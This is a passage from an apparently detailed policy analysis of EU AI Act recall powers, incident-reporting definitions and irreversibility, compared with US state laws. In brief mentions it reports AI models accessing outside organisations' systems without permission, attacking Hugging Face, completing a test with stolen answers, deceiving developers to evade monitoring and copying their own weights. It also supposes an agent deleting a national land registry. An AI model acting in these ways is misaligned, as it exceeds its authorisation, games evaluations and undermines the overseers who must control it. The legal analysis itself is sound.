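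Authorities can already act on prohibited practices and on transparency breaches that present a risk. According to Springlex (2024), a recital (an introductory paragraph explaining the Act's purpose) lists both as subjects of the procedure. The clearest targets are "nudification" apps, which generate realistic nude images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban on these apps took effect on 2 December 2026. It also covers systems built for other purposes if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from them and the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. These cases would follow the 30-day and 60-day timetable.

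The Omnibus acknowledges that providers have less control over published models. Under its recitals, a provider that runs a system through its own website or platform should follow up reports of misuse. Other providers should make corrections that are reasonable given how they released the system, for example through "open-source releases". The provider of a downloadable image generator may therefore not have to repair copies beyond its reach, but an authority could still stop it from supplying an unlawful version.

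Some systems will stay outside the procedure even after 2027. The amended Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market before the new dates only if their design later changes significantly, although the prohibitions still cover them and systems for public authorities must comply by 2030. If one unit was lawfully supplied before the relevant date, later units of the same type and model are also exempt. A company could launch a recruitment system in November 2027 and sell it unchanged for years, and an authority that found it discriminatory could not use Article 79 against it unless it involved a prohibited practice. The argument for this rule is that companies should not have to rebuild products that were lawful at launch. AI products also change often, so many exemptions should end fairly soon. But the Omnibus does not specify how large a change must be, and a company may put off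 improving a system if doing so would bring it under the Act.

### Who would give the order

Member states had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025. A week before that date most were behind schedule, according to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (2025). The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) counted national contact points in eight of the 27 member states in March 2026. The European Commission's list also had eight in April, three of them awaiting final adoption. These counts somewhat overstate the delay, because a state may have chosen an authority before the Commission lists its contact point. On 17 June 2026 artificialintelligenceact.eu counted nine states that had designated both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, the body that approves outside testers. Another 12 had partly completed the process, and six had named no authority. The Commission can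 start infringement proceedings against states that fail to designate one.

It is unclear whether any authority has yet withdrawn or recalled an AI system under the Act. The public lists name the authorities but don't include their orders. A completed case would be surprising, because the powers are four months old and there are few rules to enforce.

A state can designate an authority that lacks the engineers it needs. The 2019 regulation requires states to provide enough money and competent staff, but much other EU law has similar requirements, and governments don't always meet them. The European Union cited delays in setting up national authorities as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. The work is also spread among many bodies. Financial supervisors oversee many of the systems that banks use, existing product authorities oversee AI in medical devices, and data protection authorities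 or similar bodies oversee police and border systems. Few of these bodies are likely to have many staff who can test a neural network.

The division has some advantages. A bank supervisor knows how banks lend and can tell when a credit system is behaving strangely. Under the rules on shared evidence, not every country needs a strong team for every kind of system. Any state where a product is on the market can start a case, so a provider can't escape enforcement by basing itself in a country with a weak authority. The arrangement works only if a few authorities are good enough for the rest to rely on.

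The Omnibus moved responsibility for some of the most widely used AI systems to the Commission's AI Office. The office is now solely responsible for most systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group, and for AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine. A typical example is a chatbot sold by the developer of its underlying model. The exceptions include AI in regulated products and some systems for critical infrastructure, law enforcement and the courts. The recruitment system would stay with national authorities if the Finnish company had built it on another company's model, but would move to the AI Office if the company had trained the general-purpose model itself.

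The AI Office has the same powers over these systems as a national authority, including withdrawal and recall, though it must notify a country's authority before using them in that country's market. A company that defies an order to correct its system may have to pay up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. The AI Office can also end an investigation by making a company's promises binding, and reopen it if the company breaks them.

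Concentrating this work in one office makes sense, because 27 authorities could hardly each maintain a team able to examine the largest chatbots. But a national authority that finds one of these chatbots harmful can no longer ban it under the Act. It can ask the AI Office to step in, and the AI Office then has up to four months to say whether it will use its powers, which is too long if the system is hurting people.

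### Whether the procedure is fast enough

Anthropic obeyed the US order of June 2026 within hours. A European authority could in principle demand similar speed, because the deadline of 15 working days is a maximum and the authority may set one of a single day. But it must first evaluate the system and find a breach. Article 79 does not expressly let the authority suspend a system for a few days while it investigates, which the provisional orders in the FRONTIER Act would allow.

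Other rules let authorities act faster. The 2019 regulation has a category of "serious risk" for products that require rapid intervention, even if the harm is not immediate, and Article 18 lets an authority skip the hearing when there is no time for one. The market surveillance chapter, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IX*, gives the authority seven days to take appropriate measures after a provider reports a serious incident. An authority facing an emergency would probably find a lawful way to act within days, but it would have to combine rules from two regulations, and a nervous official may hesitate to do so against a large company with good lawyers.

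A few weeks of careful evaluation is reasonable for most of what the Act covers. A recruitment system, for example, causes harm gradually, and a mistaken ban would hurt employers and the provider for no benefit. The slow pace is harder to justify for a system that gives dangerous medical advice to thousands of people a day. Delay can also hurt a company after a ban, since a wrongly banned product may stay off a national market for six months while the Commission decides, unless a court intervenes first.

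### AI inside other products

Article 79 may not apply to the hospital's discharge software. If the software counts as a medical device, Article 74 of the AI Act replaces the procedures in Articles 79 to 83 with those of medical device law, provided that these have the same objective and give equivalent protection. The same applies to AI in toys, lifts and other regulated goods. Lawmakers wrote many of these procedures for physical objects, so a regulator used to collecting faulty pumps may not think of disabling one software feature and leaving the pump in use. But the regulator already has inspectors, contacts in hospitals and experience of judging when a recall would harm patients more than the fault does. For the discharge software, that experience is probably more useful than a specialised AI procedure.

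Since July 2026, only a few articles of the AI Act have applied to AI in machinery, and Articles 79 to 83 are not among them. The Commission must instead add AI requirements to the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. Recalls of such machines will depend on that law.

Article 79 deals with one AI system at a time, which makes a faulty model harder to correct when many products contain it. Suppose a general-purpose model gives wrong doses for children, and companies have built it into hospital software, a pharmacy's chatbot and a fitness app. The hospital software might go to a medical device regulator, the chatbot to a national AI authority, and the app to the AI Office if the model's developer also sells the app. Each authority would have to evaluate one product and order a correction to it, but none of the three orders would directly address the model. Only the Commission can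 do that, under its separate powers over general-purpose models.

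## Recall of general-purpose models by the European Commission

If the hospital software, the pharmacy's chatbot and the fitness app all use the model on its developer's servers, stopping the model would stop the error in all three at once. According to activeMind.legal's *Article 88*, a national authority cannot order the model stopped itself but may ask the Commission to use its powers.

Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, argues that a single enforcer avoids the fragmentation that has slowed enforcement of EU data protection law. The drawback is that enforcement depends entirely on the Commission's small AI Office. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the enforcement powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Christoph cites a recommendation of at least 160 staff to supervise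 general-purpose models by 2030.

The rules mostly require paperwork. Every provider needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. Providers must also document the model and inform companies that build on it, unless the model is open-source and poses no systemic risk. A systemic risk is one specific to the most advanced capabilities, with effects that can spread widely through other products. The Commission's examples include cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes that a model has such advanced capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

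### From a first question to a recall

| Step | Which models | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue with the provider | All | None |
| Information request (Article 91) | All | None for documents the Act requires; other information must be necessary to assess compliance |
| Alert from the scientific panel (Article 90) | All | Reason to suspect a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model belongs in the systemic-risk category |
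| Evaluation of compliance (Article 92) | All | The information already gathered is insufficient |
| Evaluation of risk (Article 92) | Systemic risk only | None stated; an alert is the typical reason |
| Measures to comply with basic duties (Article 93) | All | "Where necessary and appropriate" |
| Risk mitigation (Article 93) | Systemic risk only | An evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" |
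| Restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | All | "Where necessary and appropriate" |

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical dialogues with providers as the AI Office's "first tool of choice", with formal powers reserved for cases where dialogue is not enough. A formal request under the European Commission's *Article 91* must state its purpose, a deadline, and the fines for false or incomplete answers.

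Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, before it evaluates a model. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, allows the AI Office to demand access to the model's weights, the computers hosting it and anything else the provider's own employees can use. The AI Office can also make the provider switch off logging of what the evaluators do. This is a sensible precaution, because a company that could see the test questions might correct only the model's answers to those questions.

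The scientific panel consists of 60 independent experts, so an alert under Article 90 of the EU AI Act needs a majority of at least 31 votes. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers. But an alert does not oblige it to act, and the later steps have no fixed deadlines.

A provider can avoid a recall by offering to reduce a systemic risk. The Commission may make the offer binding and close the case, a process Christoph compares to settlements in EU competition cases. The Commission can reopen proceedings if the provider breaks its commitments or the risk changes significantly. Anthropic's promises to the US Commerce Department in June 2026 served a similar purpose, but they came only after a shutdown.

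### An unclear threshold

The Commission does not have to take these steps in order. Oddly, Article 93 requires an evaluation and a serious concern before the Commission can request risk mitigation, but requires neither for a recall, which is far more drastic. On a literal reading, the Commission could recall any general-purpose model whenever it thought this necessary and appropriate.

A court would probably read the power more narrowly. The recital reproduced by Springlex describes recall as a way to enforce the provider's obligations, which suggests that the Commission can order a recall only if the provider has breached one. A company could also argue that a recall is disproportionate if mitigation would be enough.

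On this reading, the Commission might be unable to recall the model that gives wrong doses for children. None of the basic duties requires a model's answers to be correct, so the developer may have followed them all. The error is probably not a systemic risk, because such a risk must be specific to advanced capabilities and weaker models make the same kind of mistake. The case would then go back to the national authorities. The procedure is much better suited to a model that helped users build a biological weapon.

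Under the implementing regulation, the Commission can also order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it has finished investigating. It may do so if the provider appears to have broken the Act and there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or certain other public interests. The regulation sets no maximum duration for these measures, whereas the American FRONTIER Act would limit a provisional order to 45 days.

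A company may be able to challenge the Commission's power to impose interim bans. The AI Act authorised the Commission to write detailed rules for evaluations and fines, and the company could argue that interim bans go beyond that. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model. If the company won, the Commission could still use Article 93, but it would normally have to hear the provider first, under the same rule that binds national authorities.

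### Fines for ignoring a request

The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a request under Article 93. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* limits the fine to 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same limit applies to breaking the rules for models, withholding information and refusing access for an evaluation. Christoph gives a limit of 1% for the last two, but Article 101 does not set a separate limit for them.

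A fine of 3% would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet, but that is only about eleven days' revenue. A company that earns much of its income from one model in Europe might therefore find it cheaper to pay than to comply. The Commission could presumably fine it again if it kept refusing. Few large companies would want that fight, but if one did, the Commission has no means of its own to shut the model down.

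### What it means to recall a model

The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, but Article 93 applies both words to models. Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*, which inserts the Act's definitions into the text of the article, has a definition of "making available" that expressly includes general-purpose models, but none for withdrawing or recalling a model. The implementing regulation does not supply one either. In legal commentary, Christoph and the Future of Life Institute both list the power without explaining which copies of a model it covers.

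The obvious solution is to apply the definitions for AI systems to models, so that recalling a model would include disabling it. This works well for some copies of a model but badly for others.

The provider of a hosted model would cut off its customers in the EU, including those who use the model through another company's cloud service. It could probably keep serving the rest of the world, because the Act regulates the European market. Providers can estimate a user's location fairly easily, unlike a user's nationality, which Anthropic could not check in June. Some Europeans would get around the block by disguising their location, though a hospital or bank is unlikely to do so.

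A recall would be easier if the provider had prepared for one, which Article 93 does not require. Some providers are preparing anyway. OpenAI told two members of Congress in September that it was building automated shutdown capabilities (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability*). For now, its staff pause an agent's activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert was false. That system is for misbehaving agents, but a company that can stop its own agents quickly should also be able to cut off service to a region.

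The meaning of recall matters most where a European customer has licensed a model and runs its own copy. The provider can end the licence, stop sending updates and ask the customer to delete the weights. If the definition of recall for AI systems also applies to models, these steps may be enough, because a recall only has to aim to have the model returned or taken out of use. But the customer may refuse to delete its copy, and the Commission could not order it to do so, because Article 93 lets the Commission address only providers. If the customer had changed its copy so much that it counted as the provider of a new model, the Commission could address it, but only in a separate case about that model.

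For open weights, a recall would achieve little more than a withdrawal. The Commission can stop the provider from publishing the weights, even if it does so free of charge. The provider could also ask websites such as Hugging Face to remove their copies, but it could not remove copies that people had already downloaded. Other cloud companies might keep offering the model to European customers. Since they did not develop it, they are probably not providers whom the Commission could address under Article 93.

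### Products built on a recalled model

Recalling a model does not automatically make the products built on it unlawful. Products that depend on a hosted model stop working until their makers find and check a replacement. A product that contains its own copy can keep working, and a national authority that wanted to stop it would have to open a separate case.

The Future of Life Institute notes that the AI Office must give a national authority any information about a model that it needs to finish investigating a high-risk system. The Commission's findings would also be strong evidence. But the authority would still need a legal ground for stopping the product, and most of the high-risk rules do not apply yet. For now, Europeans could lose access to a model on its developer's website while products running their own copies of it stayed on sale.

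The problem is smaller for chatbots sold by the developer of the underlying model. The Act clearly defines the recall of a system, so the AI Office could recall most of these chatbots as systems and avoid an argument about what it means to recall a model. However, it would have to meet the conditions for acting against a system.

Businesses that build products on a general-purpose model have little formal say in its recall. If they think the model's provider has broken the rules, they can complain through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). But the right to be heard before a recall belongs to the model's provider, and neither Article 93 nor the implementing regulation requires the Commission to consult the businesses that would lose the model. The Commission would be wise to consult them anyway, since they know best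 what would stop working without it.

### What the Commission has done so far

The powers have applied since 2 August 2026, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirms. Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the rules.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that they went to dozens of companies. The requests covered security, safety and copyright, and providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions.

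On 11 September, in response to a question about OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases and where necessary". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considers it new for the Commission to mention a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents. The Commission would not say which versions of the models were available in the EU.

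Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports, citing Euronews, that the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient. The incidents were the attack on Hugging Face and a case in which a recent Anthropic model accessed the systems of three outside organisations without permission. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers them. One difficulty is that the Act applies to providers that place a model on the European market, and one of the models behind the Hugging Face attack was unreleased. The Commission can hardly recall a model that nobody in Europe has received, though it might try to use an interim measure to block its release.

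There is no public sign that the Commission has moved from asking questions to taking an Article 93 measure. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, still described the OpenAI and Anthropic cases as questioning on 24 November. The closest precedent Christoph gives is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened its first cases under that law within months but imposed no fines in the first year. If it handles AI models in the same way, binding commitments are a more likely first result than a recall.

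## Irreversibility in legal definitions of incidents and risk

In November 2026 the European Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents had happened and where they had affected the EU, according to Uuk. An authority should not normally have to ask, because the AI Act obliges providers to report serious incidents. Much therefore depends on what counts as one. Article 3(49) of the Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm:

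- someone's death or serious damage to their health;
- a "serious and irreversible disruption" of the way critical infrastructure is managed or run;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that are intended to protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Only the infrastructure category requires irreversibility. Harm to a patient who recovers fully after a week in intensive care still counts in the health category, and the rights category does not include the word "serious". The definition does not explain the difference. Lawmakers may have added "irreversible" to exclude routine power cuts and network failures, which are common and usually end within hours. But "serious" alone could have excluded these, and "irreversible" also excludes some very bad failures.

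### The Commission's draft guidance

Article 73 of the Act sets out the duty to report and required the Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025. The Commission missed that date, published a draft in September 2025 and took comments until 7 November. In *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, the law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026. No final version appears to have been published yet. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still lists the guidance as a draft in *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page that reflects the July 2026 Omnibus.

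Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, a disruption is serious if, for example, it might imminently threaten people's lives or physical safety, destroys key infrastructure, or disrupts social and economic activities. Almost any long outage would fit the last example, so in practice most cases would depend on whether the disruption is irreversible.

The draft gives five signs that a disruption is irreversible:

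- it requires rebuilding physical infrastructure, or destroys specialised equipment that is not readily available;
- it contaminates water, soil or air;
- it destroys or corrupts essential records, such as patient data or civil registries, that nobody can reliably restore or reconstruct;
- it permanently disables a critical point in a network, such as a rail junction or power substation, that would take years to repair or replace;
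- it destroys a satellite that would take years to replace.

The draft treats "irreversible" as meaning something like "very slow or difficult to repair". This is a sensible interpretation, since almost no damage to infrastructure is impossible to repair. An electricity company can eventually rebuild a substation, and a government can launch another satellite. But the draft's signs of irreversibility are uneven. A disabled substation counts only if the repair would take years, while contamination has no minimum duration, so a chemical spill that clears within a week might count.

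Reversibility also matters in the property and environment category, but only as one factor among several. Under the draft, providers should consider whether damaged property can be restored to its former state, its cultural value, and the effect on people's livelihoods. For environmental damage, the draft uses a list of factors from EU criminal law that includes reversibility. In the health category, the draft expressly covers temporary impairment of a body function.

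### Two, ten and fifteen days

A provider must report as soon as it has established that its system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. The final deadline depends on the harm.

| Type of serious incident | Latest report after the provider or deployer becomes aware |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| "Widespread infringement", roughly a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several member states | 2 days |
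| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

A provider has ten days to report a death but only two to report a ruined substation, probably because an infrastructure failure can endanger many more people while it lasts, whereas a death is already final. Two days is very little time to find out whether damage is permanent, so the draft tells providers to send an initial report if they don't yet know. On the second day of a blackout, for example, engineers may be unable to tell whether a damaged transformer is beyond repair. The provider would then have to report the blackout, even if the transformer turned out to be repairable. This rule would therefore require reports in many more cases than the definition alone does.

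A deployer that identifies a serious incident must inform the provider immediately, which means within 24 hours under the draft. If the provider does not answer within another 24 hours, the deployer must report the incident itself. The provider must investigate, and it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. This could conflict with a fast repair, for instance if restoring a system overwrites its logs. The conflict is manageable because the provider only has to inform the authorities first and does not need their permission.

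An exemption in Article 73(9) is a much larger problem. It lets some providers of high-risk systems report only breaches of fundamental rights under the AI Act, because other EU laws already give them equivalent duties to report incidents. The draft applies this exemption to every AI system that serves as a safety component in the supply of electricity, water, gas or heating, in road traffic or in critical digital infrastructure, on the grounds that two directives, one on the resilience of critical entities and one on cybersecurity (NIS2), already require companies in these sectors to report. As a result, providers of the AI systems most likely to disrupt critical infrastructure would never have to report such a disruption under the AI Act.

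The same draft suggests the opposite in an earlier passage, which is hard to reconcile with this one. According to that passage, if an electricity company reports a severe disruption under NIS2, the provider of the AI system that caused it should also treat it as a serious incident, provided that the disruption is irreversible. The Act supports the earlier passage, because the exemption covers a *provider* that is subject to equivalent rules, and a software company that sells to an electricity company may well not be subject to them.

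The question is theoretical for now. The reporting duty covers only high-risk systems, so it will start when the postponed high-risk rules begin to apply, in December 2027 at the earliest, as Latvijas Banka confirms.

### Four hard cases

Assume that the high-risk rules already apply and that the final guidance will match the draft.

| Case | Must the provider report it under Article 73? | Category and deadline |
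|---|---|---|
| Two-day blackout, fully repaired | No, unless it also caused another listed harm or its permanence was unclear | None for the blackout itself |
| Land registry destroyed, with only an old backup | Only if the AI system is high-risk and nobody can reliably rebuild the records | Infrastructure, 2 days |
| Leaked model weights | No | None |
| One wrong benefit decision, later corrected | Probably not | None |
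| Thousands of discriminatory benefit decisions, later corrected | Yes | Rights, 15 days |

Suppose an AI system that balances a regional electricity grid mistakenly cuts off power to a million people for two days, and engineers then restart the grid without replacing anything. The disruption was serious but not irreversible, so the infrastructure category does not apply. Its consequences may still be reportable. If a patient died because a ventilator at home lost power, the health category applies, with a ten-day deadline. If a glass factory's furnace cooled and cracked, that may be serious harm to property, which the draft defines as the furnace no longer working for its purpose and the damage exceeding 5 percent of its price. However, the draft's exemption for electricity systems would leave only breaches of rights to report. The grid operator would report the blackout under the other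 directives, but to authorities responsible for cybersecurity or critical infrastructure, which may not ask whether the same AI system runs elsewhere.

Suppose a government office tells an AI agent to remove duplicate entries from the national land registry, and the agent deletes the whole registry. The latest working backup is eight months old. Whether the loss is irreversible depends on who else kept records of the sales and mortgages since then. If notaries and banks have them all, clerks can slowly reconstruct the registry. If some are missing, the restored registry will list the wrong owner for some homes and will be hard to call reliable. The draft mentions civil registries as an example, and a national land registry is probably critical infrastructure too.

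A provider may have no duty to report under Article 73 even when its tool destroys records, which is close to a textbook example of irreversible disruption. The Act's list of high-risk uses does not include general record-keeping, so a tool for cleaning up databases is probably not a high-risk system, whatever it destroys. The draft also extends the exemption to central government bodies that must report under the other directives.

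If an employee of the company in the earlier example puts its model's weights on a file-sharing site, nobody can collect every copy. Few events in AI are harder to reverse, but under Article 3(49) irreversibility matters only if critical infrastructure stops working. The leak alone does not kill anyone or disrupt anything. If a criminal later uses a copy to attack a hospital, the leak might count as an indirect cause, but this is doubtful because the draft limits indirect causes to a system's intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse.

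A public agency's system might wrongly end a woman's disability benefit, which the agency then restores with back pay six weeks later. Such systems are on the high-risk list. If the error was discriminatory, the Act's wording would seem to cover even this one decision, because the rights category has no threshold of seriousness. The draft adds one by covering only breaches that significantly interfere with rights "on a large scale". A system that cut off thousands of people because of their ethnicity would meet that threshold, even if the agency later repaid them all. That is the right result, because someone who goes six weeks without income can lose a home that back pay will not recover. If the woman could not afford her medicine and ended up in hospital, the health category would cover her case even if nobody else was affected.

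Another exception applies if the hospital's discharge software is a medical device. Its provider then reports only breaches of fundamental rights under the AI Act, and reports patient harm from a wrong dose through the reporting system for medical devices.

### How other definitions compare

The Commission wants reporting under the AI Act to match the OECD's work as far as possible. The OECD's 2024 paper *Defining AI incidents and related terms* ranks events by severity. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to harm. An AI incident is an event that has caused harm, including any disruption of critical infrastructure. A serious incident involves graver harm, and for critical infrastructure the threshold is "serious and irreversible disruption", the same phrase the AI Act uses. A disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society so badly that it may be unable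 to cope using its own resources.

On this scale, the repaired blackout is an incident and the leak is at least a hazard, although neither is a serious incident under the AI Act. The definition of a disaster does not depend on reversibility. A flooded town may have suffered a disaster even if it recovers within a year with outside help, and the loss of one satellite can be irreversible without being a disaster. The OECD can define all these terms broadly because its definitions do not by themselves oblige any company to report.

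American state laws do not use irreversibility. According to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in the Institute for Law & AI commentary *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a "critical safety incident" identically. Three of the four types require actual harm. For stolen weights or a loss of control, a death or bodily injury is enough. For other catastrophes, the harm must reach more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth type requires no harm and covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

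Like SB 1047, the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 covered the theft or escape of model weights if this showed a greater risk of critical harm. Later amendments brought the law into line with California's, so a theft now has to hurt someone before it must be reported. The federal AI Kill Switch Act's definition of a "covered incident" would include concealment and loss of control even without any harm.

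Article 3(49) defines serious incidents only for AI systems, which leaves models without a definition. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act, gives the details. It uses the Act's four kinds of harm and the same deadlines of 2, 10 and 15 days, and adds serious cybersecurity breaches, with a deadline of five days. These include the theft of a model's weights and a model's copying of its own weights to an outside computer. Of the rules now in force, this one best fits the leak in the example. The Commission has also published a reporting form for these models, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing,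 which should make companies a little less reluctant to file one.

| Definition | Is irreversibility required? | Main triggers |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act: serious incident | For infrastructure only | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment; rights breaches |
| OECD: serious incident | For infrastructure only | Much the same, plus harm to communities and breaches of labour and intellectual property rights |
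| OECD: hazard | No | Plausible future harm |
| OECD: disaster | No | Disruption that a community may be unable to cope with |
| SB 53, RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315: critical safety incident | No | Injury, deaths or money; deception of the developer |
| EU code: serious incident | For infrastructure only | The AI Act's harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches |

### Irreversibility before any harm

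Regulators also consider irreversibility when deciding in advance which uses of AI need strict rules. Under Article 7 of the AI Act, the Commission can add a use to the high-risk list if it falls within an area already listed, such as employment or education, and is at least as risky as the uses already there. One criterion for this decision is how easily people can correct or reverse the outcome, given the technical means available. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which sets out the amended text, shows that the Omnibus did not change the criteria.

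Under this criterion, outcomes that harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights never count as "easily corrigible or reversible". The Commission can add a use only if it threatens one of these, so this rule covers nearly every outcome that the Commission would consider, and the criterion almost always counts in favour of adding the use. The criterion might make a difference where somebody corrects an error before it affects anyone, for example if a teacher always checks an automated exam mark before the student sees it.

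The same criteria apply when the Commission considers removing a use from the list. A company could not get its benefits software off the list by promising to repay everyone the software wrongly refused, because those refusals would still count as hard to reverse under the Act. In the Act's definition of a serious incident, however, the draft guidance generally reserves "irreversible" for losses such as a substation that will take years to replace, so the word's meaning in one article does not carry over to the other. Both positions are defensible, because a list of risky uses should err on the side of caution and a two-day deadline should apply to emergencies.

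The Code of Practice treats reversibility as a matter of degree. When a provider looks for systemic risks beyond those the code names, it considers features that make a risk more likely to be systemic, such as speed, a tendency to cascade, and harm that is difficult or impossible to reverse. None of these features is required, so a fast-spreading cyberattack could be a systemic risk even if every victim could restore its files from a backup.

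In 2024 the Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU, adopted HUDERIA, a non-binding method for assessing how AI affects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Assessors consider the scale of a possible harm, how many people it would affect, how reversible it is and how likely it is. An advantage of the method is that assessors can consider the circumstances of the people affected. For example, a six-week interruption of benefits is fairly easy to reverse for someone with savings but much harder to reverse for someone already behind on the rent.

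Irreversibility is much easier to use as a legal criterion before a system's release, when it can still prevent harm, than after an incident. Before release, regulators need only judge what kind of damage the system could do and how hard that damage would be to repair, whereas a provider responding to an incident has to know the state of a particular electrical transformer or database within days.

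### Whether the reports come too late

Reporting an irreversible disruption under Article 3(49) can help prevent others, even though it cannot reverse the first. If the software that destroyed one substation also runs in four other countries, a report may lead an authority to recall the software before it destroys substations there.

The authority could learn almost as much from a near miss as from an accident, without the harm. The Commission's original 2021 proposal covered incidents that "might have led or might lead" to serious harm, as well as those that did, but the final Act dropped these words. If an operator notices a dangerous command from its AI system and cancels it a minute before it would have burned out a transformer, Article 73 does not require a report.

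Arnold and Llerena raise a broader version of the objection against American laws. A government will hear about 50 deaths without a company's report, so officials learn little new from a law limited to such events. They test the state definition on the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which nobody was hurt, so only the deception category could apply. OpenAI's models arguably deceived the company by completing its test with stolen answers, although it is unclear whether they tried to hide this. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking skills, not to provoke an attack on an outside business, so the exception for tests may not apply. The hardest element to satisfy is a materially higher catastrophic risk, because the damage was limited. Arnold and Llerena conclude that reporting was arguably not mandatory.

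They also point out that a report is supposed to start the investigation, but officials often cannot tell whether an incident reveals deception or a higher risk until somebody has investigated it. The word "irreversible" creates the same problem, which makes the Commission's rule on initial reports valuable.

European law may have done better in this case. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the AI Act required OpenAI to report the attack but may not cover future incidents. A duty to report is also of little use if the first report lacks details that an authority needs. OpenAI told the AI Office about the attack, but the Commission later had to ask for more information, including how the company had changed its security and safety practices in response.

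The case for a narrow definition is that authorities can read only so many reports. The European Commission says in its draft that without a filter, authorities would receive a flow of information requiring no action. This concern is serious because the draft counts misclassifications, drops in accuracy and temporary downtime as incidents, and a widely used AI system may produce these every day. The AI Office has a few dozen people evaluating models, and they could easily miss an important warning among thousands of trivial ones. Companies also need to know what to report. DLA Piper (2025) describes broad industry criticism that many terms in the existing definition are vague or undefined. The phrase "might lead to harm" would be even vaguer.

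Some filter on incident reports is justified, but irreversibility is a poor one. It selects incidents by how long the repair takes, which has little to do with how much an authority could learn from them. A two-day blackout caused by a flaw in software that ten countries use is far more important to know about than a lost satellite whose fault engineers already understand. If the guidance defined "serious" more strictly, that word alone would keep the number of reports low, because large blackouts are rare.

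NIS2 is a possible model for getting earlier warnings without too much paperwork. It covers incidents that are merely capable of causing severe disruption, but at first requires only an early warning within 24 hours. A fuller notification is due within 72 hours, and a final report a month after that. Arnold and Llerena propose a similar approach for AI, in which laws would define incidents broadly where the report is short and narrowly where disclosure is more burdensome. Companies would have to report model theft and loss of control even if no harm resulted. They could report less urgent events periodically, and anonymise or combine them.

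If wider duties require a company to report every worrying test result, it may prefer to test less. Arnold and Llerena propose requiring a minimum standard of risk assessment, so that a company can't avoid reporting by not looking for risks. That would work only if somebody checked the assessments, which again takes staff.

The Commission cannot remove the word "irreversible" from the Act through guidance. In the final version of the guidance, it can keep the rule on initial reports and limit the infrastructure exemption to providers that actually report under another law. If it keeps the exemption as drafted, the two-day deadline for irreversible disruption will apply in very few cases.

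## Laws that already require an activity to be reversible

A few laws allow an activity only if somebody can undo it. The AI Act has one such rule, for tests of high-risk systems on real people, whereas under its incident rules irreversibility matters only after something has gone wrong. Laws on nuclear waste, genetically modified crops and medicines have dealt with similar problems for decades, with mixed results.

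### Real-world tests under the AI Act

A company that wants to test a high-risk system on actual job applicants or benefit claimants before selling it must meet the eleven conditions in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60*. The last is that the system's predictions, recommendations or decisions "can be effectively reversed and disregarded".

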